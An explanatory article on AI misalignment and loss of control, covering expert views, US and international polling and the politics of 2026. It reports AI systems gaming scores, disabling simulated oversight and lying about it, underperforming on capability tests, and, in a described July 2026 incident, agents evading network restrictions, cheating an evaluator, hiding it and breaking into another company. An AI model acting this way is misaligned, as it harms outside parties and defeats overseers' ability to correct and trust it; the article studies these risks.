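# Public and policy responses to the risk that AI systems pursue goals at odds with human interests

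## What is the worry, and how does it differ from other worries about AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, both raised this possibility, and it remained an academic subject for decades. Legislatures have taken it up since companies began selling AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Most laws describe the danger by its result, loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, and the one researchers discuss most.

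### From a bad target to a lost system

Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer customer complaints. The company wants its customers' problems fixed, but it has no easy way to measure that, so it rewards the system for the share of complaints marked "resolved". During training, the system tries many kinds of reply, and those that raise the score are reinforced. Some replies fix the problem, while others wear customers down until they stop writing, which also gets the complaint marked "resolved". The system may well end up favoring the second kind, even though nobody asked for it and the system has no ill will toward anyone.

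Researchers call this goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the target was specified correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

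So far the company has a bad product, which it can withdraw. For anyone to lose control of the system, it must also be able to act. If the company gives it access to the complaints database, the email server and a cloud computing account, it can mark complaints "resolved" without contacting the customer.

A system that can plan ahead also has an incentive to avoid correction. The managers notice the trick and plan to retrain the system, which would then close fewer complaints. Delaying the retraining would keep the number of closed complaints up, so the system has a reason to delay it even without an instinct for survival. The general argument is called instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost any objective is easier to reach for a system that has plenty of resources,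 stays switched on and meets no interference, so a system that pursues its objective persistently enough will tend to seek these things.

Last, oversight has to fail. The managers rely on tests and logs to see what the system does. If it behaves well only under test, or can edit the logs, they find out about its bad behavior only after the fact. If by then they cannot undo what it has done or switch it off, they have lost control.

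The evidence is thinner for the later steps in this path. Mistaken objectives are common in both products and laboratories. An early version of one leading chatbot, for example, told a user "I can blackmail you", which no one had intended. Companies now sell AI systems that can take actions. Resistance to correction has appeared mostly in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it, and that some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. The "at all costs" instruction accounts for much of the first result.

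Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need in order to escape control, rating whether each study measured what it claimed to measure and whether its finding would hold outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence overall "weakly plausible", meaning that it exists but has serious flaws, not that the danger is improbable. Strategic deception had the broadest support. Two studies of autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself to new machines, had conflicting results. The reviewers leaned against the claim that systems have situational awareness, or knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, because the strongest study found against it and the favourable ones could not separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. The review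 by Uuk and colleagues covers systems only up to mid-2025. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so its caution is unlikely to reflect a bias against the worry.

Oversight has failed outside the laboratory at least once. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, writes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that the agents had got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that "no human directed the individual steps". The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*.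 People then regained control, and a system that nobody can stop by any means remains a prediction.

### Who is harmed, who is at fault, and who can sue

Public argument tends to run several complaints about AI together. They differ in ways that matter to a court and to a politician.

| Worry | Who suffers | Who is at fault | Remedy under existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Victims of the fraud or attack | The person who used the system | Criminal law reaches the user; the developer's share is open to dispute |
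| Unreliable output | Whoever relied on it | Usually the business that offered it | Negligence, consumer and product law |
| Copyright | Authors, artists, publishers | The developer, if the copying was unlawful | Infringement suits |
| Bias | People wrongly refused a job, a loan or a service | The organisation that relied on the system, sometimes its supplier | Discrimination and data protection law |
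| Job losses | Workers | Often nobody, in the legal sense | Notice, severance and unemployment pay, where they exist |
| Misalignment | Outsiders and users; at the extreme, everyone | Unsettled, since nobody ordered the act | Possible civil claims after a contained incident; none of use after an irreversible one |

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. The system does what its user wants. Misuse and misalignment overlap somewhat, because someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, and because skills such as hacking and persuasion are equally useful to a criminal and a misaligned agent. Still, it is usually clear who is at fault, and when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write his letters, it is the fraudster.

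Unreliable output is easy to confuse with misalignment, since in both cases the system does something nobody wanted. The UN panel distinguished the two in a passage reproduced in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and such errors tend to become less common as systems become more capable. When a system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's, greater capability can make the problem worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. A chatbot that invents a refund policy is an example of the first problem, which existing law can address. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

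People harmed by copyright infringement or bias involving AI can usually identify whom to sue and under which law, though proof can be hard to get. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, but courts are still deciding how far training on copyrighted work is itself lawful. On bias, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 already cited the Equality Act and rules on personal data.

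Job losses are different because an employer who replaces a worker with software has in most cases done nothing illegal. The size of the harm is also in doubt. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers who want more than severance pay have to ask a legislature for it, but they have unions, and their votes are concentrated in particular places.

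Existing law is poorly suited to misalignment. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human". But computer-crime statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on what a person knew or intended, and a developer whose agents break into another company may not have intended the break-in. The victim may have a civil claim for negligence, but Bengio and colleagues describe liability for agents as an open problem, especially where many agents interact and investigators struggle to establish when and how the failure occurred.

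Compensation would not help in the severe case, because there may be no one able to pay or collect it. People who take that case seriously therefore ask for rules that bind developers before the harm, such as tests, limits on access and powers to stop a system. The public they speak for has mostly not been hurt yet, which makes it harder to represent in court or at a hearing than, for example, authors whose books were pirated.

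### How the idea entered official language

In 2021 the idea appeared in government documents, but with little commitment to act on it. In one sentence of the UK strategy, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's and whose goals do not match ours. The next paragraph turned to risks "here and now", beginning with deepfakes and misinformation. The resulting action, ninth in a list of ten, was a promise to coordinate work across government on assessing long-term risks, and it put no duty on any company.

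The same month, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed in *Our Common Agenda* that a global digital compact could promote regulation of AI "to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". He used "aligned" more loosely than the British text, which used it in the researchers' sense. Guterres was writing about the values that should govern a technology, and a biased hiring tool would violate those as much as a runaway agent would. Also in September 2021, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms. They did not use "aligned" in the researchers' sense, but they said that people should be able to end an AI system's operation at any time and that AI should remain "always under human control".

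"Control" has lasted as a term for this worry. It appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a UK summit in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the four systemic risks that developers must assess. The term probably lasted because of how the terms are defined. To call a system "misaligned", one has to say with whom, and Bengio and colleagues say this could be developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A legislator would have to choose among these, and if she chose developers, a model that served its developer against the public would count as aligned.

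Misalignment is also hard to prove, because nobody can yet determine with confidence what objective a model pursues, whereas an inspector can check whether staff were able to shut the system down. A rule about control also allows for different methods. Uuk and colleagues point out that alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards might control even a misaligned system.

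The term "loss of control" is vague. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control can also result from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Bengio and colleagues describe a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes nominal. A law against "loss of control" could in principle cover all of these cases, but a shutdown switch would do little about the passive form.

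### How likely experts think it is

Bengio and colleagues do not give a probability for loss of control. They report that some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be, with human extinction the worst possible outcome. They attribute the split to disagreements about how capable future systems will be, whether such systems will tend to act against human intentions, and how much access people will give them. In February 2026, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, in part because agents lost track of long tasks. That last point is now somewhat out of date, since agents working together sustained the July breach for more than two days.

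People who do give numbers differ mainly because they are estimating different things. In lectures in November 2026, published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built as fast as they could. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In September he had given 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, in *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In December 2024 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had given 10 to 20% for human extinction within thirty years. These estimates cover different events and periods, and the coin flip assumes a pace of development that Christiano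 hopes will not happen. All three are personal judgements, since there is no record of past takeovers to calibrate them against.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the more careful sceptics, and both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that businesses hand consequential decisions to AI systems slowly, and only after the systems have proved reliable on less important ones, so a system prone to disastrously misreading its instructions would fail long before it held any real power. For the remaining danger, they recommended familiar engineering safeguards such as restricted permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is dismissive because he does not expect today's language models to reach human-level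 intelligence.

The July breach provides evidence both for and against the Princeton argument. The agents broke out during testing, so the slow pace of commercial adoption offered no protection. But ordinary measures stopped the breach, and in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said its default interpretation was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

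Whether the breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That definition is consistent with what Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in November, that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Lianhe Zaobao used the stricter definition in *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* and concluded that one intrusion is far from a system that can hold resources and block human intervention over time. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two definitions reflect different uses of the term more than a split between opposing groups.

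The experts disagree about how the danger changes as models improve. If what happened in July was mainly a lapse in security, better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repetitions. The panel also described a more serious possibility, that current training leads agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. In that case, a more capable agent will be better at getting around the safeguards that stopped this one. The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

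## How many people share it, and how does it rank against their other fears?

In polls, between 60 and 75% of Americans say they see some danger to humanity from AI. The share is much lower, in some surveys only a few per cent, when pollsters make people choose between that danger and others or ask which issues matter most to them. Each figure is probably about right for the question asked.

### The polls of September 2026

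Six national polls began in the United States between 13 and 28 September 2026, during a month of alarming AI news. The Hugging Face breach had happened two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of the big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In one of the polls, a Reuters/Ipsos survey described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news of the calls for a slowdown.

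In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers. It reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

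Quinnipiac also asked the same people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans, 33% chose agents, 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion. When people could pick only one, more were worried about misuse than misalignment. A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted between 16 and 18 September, found the same order. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do it.

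The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 22% saw a very small risk or none, and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

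The 17% is hard to interpret. People who really thought that AI would almost certainly kill everyone would presumably talk about little else. Some of them may have clicked carelessly, a known problem with online panels that anyone can join. For this reason, Roser (2026) left such panels out of the comparison of US surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. One such panel had found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

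A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about control of AI without mentioning extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Few people would call human control unimportant, but respondents did rate some goals lower than others. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives the poll's dates as 24 to 28 September. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and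 8% thought it was too slow.

### One worry, six numbers

Two older surveys used questions about extinction that were less likely to invite agreement. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction through AI was likely and, separately, which two issues mattered most to them. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list that included nuclear war and climate change.

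| What people had to do | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% moderate or higher |
| Choose between harm by AI agents and harm by people using AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 33% chose agents |
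| Say whether human extinction through AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Name their two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |
| Pick the likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A few per cent picked AI |

The same person, without changing her mind, can be counted in the first two rows of the table but not in the other four. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in her children's lifetime. She tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, since 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and for Politico she ticks "moderate". In the forced choice she picks people, because she has read more about hackers than about runaway agents. She tells The Argument that extinction is unlikely, because 5% is a low probability. She thinks nuclear war is more likely, and she votes on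 rent and health care.

The first row is the easiest to over-read because Quinnipiac's question includes both "could" and "potentially", so anyone who thinks the danger is more than negligible can reasonably answer yes. The answers may also reflect a general dislike of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of 1,397 adults surveyed in March 2026 were very concerned about AI in general. Six months later, the same share were very concerned about human survival.

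The forced-choice question, by contrast, understates the fear of runaway agents. People who fear misuse and runaway agents almost equally have to pick one, so 33% is the share who put agents first, and the share who fear them at all must be larger. Rethink Priorities ran the survey in the last row before companies sold agents that could break into computer systems, and AI would probably rank higher in a repeat.

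### Against jobs, privacy and electricity bills

The longest list of AI worries comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The center asked a randomly recruited panel what effect AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. Most respondents expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news (51%). The figure was 43% for the creative arts, the item closest to copyright, and 38% for household utility costs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

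Annenberg warns against treating this as a single ranking, because it asked about six of the areas in June and July and the other seven in February and March. The list also omits loss of control. The closest to a direct comparison is the AP-NORC question on government priorities, where human control and the protection of workers ranked about equally.

As with extinction, people expect the harm from AI job losses to fall mostly on others. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. With data centres, people can expect the harm to fall on them, because each one is built in a particular community. In the same poll, 65% opposed one in their community and 24% supported it, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason.

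Chapman University in California runs an annual survey that asks how afraid people are of each item on a long list. NORC conducted the 2026 survey online among 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April. AI harming politics ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and AI harming the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Corrupt officials ranked first with 61.1%, and a new world war ranked second with 58%. AI is in the top ten for the first time, according to the Greek headline, but Chapman had not asked specific questions about AI before, so the survey cannot show whether the fear has grown.

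The Argument's poll gives the least reason to expect that fear of extinction will turn into votes. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but a quarter of all voters thought so and did not pick AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, barely more than the 5 or 6% of everyone else who did.

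Part of the explanation may be that people see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which robots kill everybody, and said he could do nothing to control AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

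### What changed after July 2026

Opinion in the United States had turned against AI well before the Hugging Face breach. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, the figure was 55%. In late September, after the breach, it was 53%, a difference within the margin of error.

The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly also barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February, seven months before AP-NORC's September poll. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure rises to 75%, so the share may even have fallen by September. YouGov found 71% saying "too fast" in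 early May.

Opinion has been similarly flat on questions that set safety against the race with other countries. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara, 2025). In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos asked adults a similar question, and 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said to stay ahead.

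The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, though a three-point difference could be sampling noise. The clearest change in any repeated question is about data centres. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July, and opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% across the two full samples. Most of the second interviews took place before the breach was public knowledge, so the breach cannot explain the rise. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, but neither change was statistically significant.

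Such a striking event may have changed the answers so little because it confirmed what most people already thought. Someone who said in February that AI was moving too fast could only say so again in September, even if their worry had grown from mild to strong or had become a reason for voting. The Argument's figures might have shown such a shift, but they date from before July.

### What people want done

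Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, and fewer want them to stop. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

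Politico's poll had no such middle option. It asked people whether AI was already advanced enough that developers should pause, or whether they should keep building more powerful models for the sake of the benefits. Of those polled, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to keep building, and 22% did not know. Some of the 48% would presumably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had listed one, so the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll is a better guide to support for a halt. Even that halt would last only until somebody had checked the systems.

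Support for rules is larger still. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% called it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI (74% very important and 17% somewhat important), while 3% said it was not so important and 4% not important at all. Respondents also supported, by 86% to 9%, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters add such phrases to find out whether support is serious, but this one tests very little because most respondents want slower development anyway.

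People are much less sure who should write the rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Earlier in the year, Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Pointer reports that 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party on the issue, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and a third were not sure.

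### Party and age

Fear of extinction from AI crosses party lines in the United States. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 17% of each group thought destruction was almost certain. The groups differed more over a pause, which Harris voters favoured by 58% to 28% and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

The partisan gap seems to be growing. Between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The increase from 5 points to 22 is only suggestive because the polls came from different pollsters, but a question YouGov has repeated since 2023 also shows a growing divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI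 ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

The parties also differ on how serious the risks are. In a September survey reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and some of his supporters may be following his lead, though no poll has tested that. The parties differ less on regulation. Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026 and reported in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The sample was not random, so the percentages deserve less weight than the small gap between them.

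Opinions of AI have worsened fastest among young adults. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among all adults, the share was 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023.

How far this extends to loss of control is less clear. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over said AI was developing too fast. But in YouGov's late May poll, 28% of adults under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults. When Quinnipiac asked about general concern in March, the share who were concerned ranged only from 78 to 82% across the generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers. The young do stand out on jobs, where 81% of Gen Z expected fewer opportunities. A bad job market for graduates may explain more of their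 hostility than fear of runaway agents.

### Outside the United States

Public First asked Politico's questions of more than 2,000 people in each of the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, France and Canada on the same September days. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in each of these countries and the United States, 55 to 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 22 to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Between 45 and 51% supported a pause, and 31 to 40% wanted development to continue.

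People outside the United States share the worry, though Americans hold the extreme version of it more often. In the United States, 17% thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of about 11% in the other five countries and 12% across all six. Party loyalties also matter less in Europe and Canada, where wariness of fast development is common among supporters of very different parties.

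Worry about AI seems to have risen in Britain in September, judging by YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings about the technology.

General attitudes to AI vary far more between countries than Politico's six countries suggest. In a survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, Pew found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% were in South Korea. That survey did not include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can also like current AI products and still fear losing control of future systems.

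## How did the worry become political pressure?

The worry reached politicians through open letters, incidents, organised campaigns and an election. The incidents of 2026 had the clearest influence on proposals about loss of control. The US midterm elections that November influenced more politicians, but mostly on data centres and electricity bills.

### Open letters

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually added their names. No large laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own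 AI company, xAI. But a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied to the letter. They found some of it alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked the US and EU leaders to call a summit.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific demands, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it next to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. The UK government announced the Bletchley summit within about a week of the statement. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads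 of the same three companies a few days before it came out, so it may have sped up a decision he was already close to making.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a letter with a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual fields). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill closely resembles the letter's demand, but it also came two months after the Hugging Face breach, so it can't be attributed to the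 letter alone.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of their own work. By September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used nearly the same phrase as the title of an essay. Employees have leverage over AI companies that outside signatories lack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million political donation amid protests from staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Such protests put pressure on the company, though, and affect politicians only indirectly.

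### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach became public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion of 11 to 13 July on 16 July but could not say who was responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the next day it concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them.

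OpenAI and two outside groups published their findings on 26 August. One of the groups, METR, measures what AI agents can do. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack while taking a test of hacking skill. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Like the imagined complaints system, they were pursuing a score, but they broke through another company's defences to do it.

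In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Because the incident affected a government service, Australian ministers had a direct interest in how a foreign company supervises its agents.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

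These events gave legislators a named victim and a named developer, which the open letters never could. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Several proposals closely match the facts of the breach. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let hacking victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents.

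Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. The bill included incident reporting and an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model. The breach can explain why more members of Congress took an interest in such measures, but some of the measures predate it.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of extinction, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. Wiblin wants AI development slowed, and he names no member of Congress who changed position. The timing fits his account, at least for the hacks. But he thinks Congress still lacks a majority large enough to override a presidential veto of strong rules, and he guesses that getting one would take another shock at least as great.

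### Campaigns and money

The newest campaign seeks to halt all frontier AI development. A group called Irreplaceable launched the seven-figure effort in the first week of December 2026 and modelled it on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation.

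The original nuclear freeze movement is a mixed precedent. It won most of the state referendums it got onto the ballot in November 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year, but the United States and the Soviet Union never froze their arsenals. Irreplaceable began too recently to have changed anything.

Much larger sums have come from people in the AI industry, on both sides. Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, funds that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Public First, a network formed to counter it, followed a few months later. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, the non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

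| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

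The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway.

The Bores race was the closest thing to a direct contest over AI safety. Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, ran in June's Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He lost although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so money alone did not decide the race. Sledge, working from federal filings, puts the two networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. The result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, since people choose a member of Congress for many reasons.

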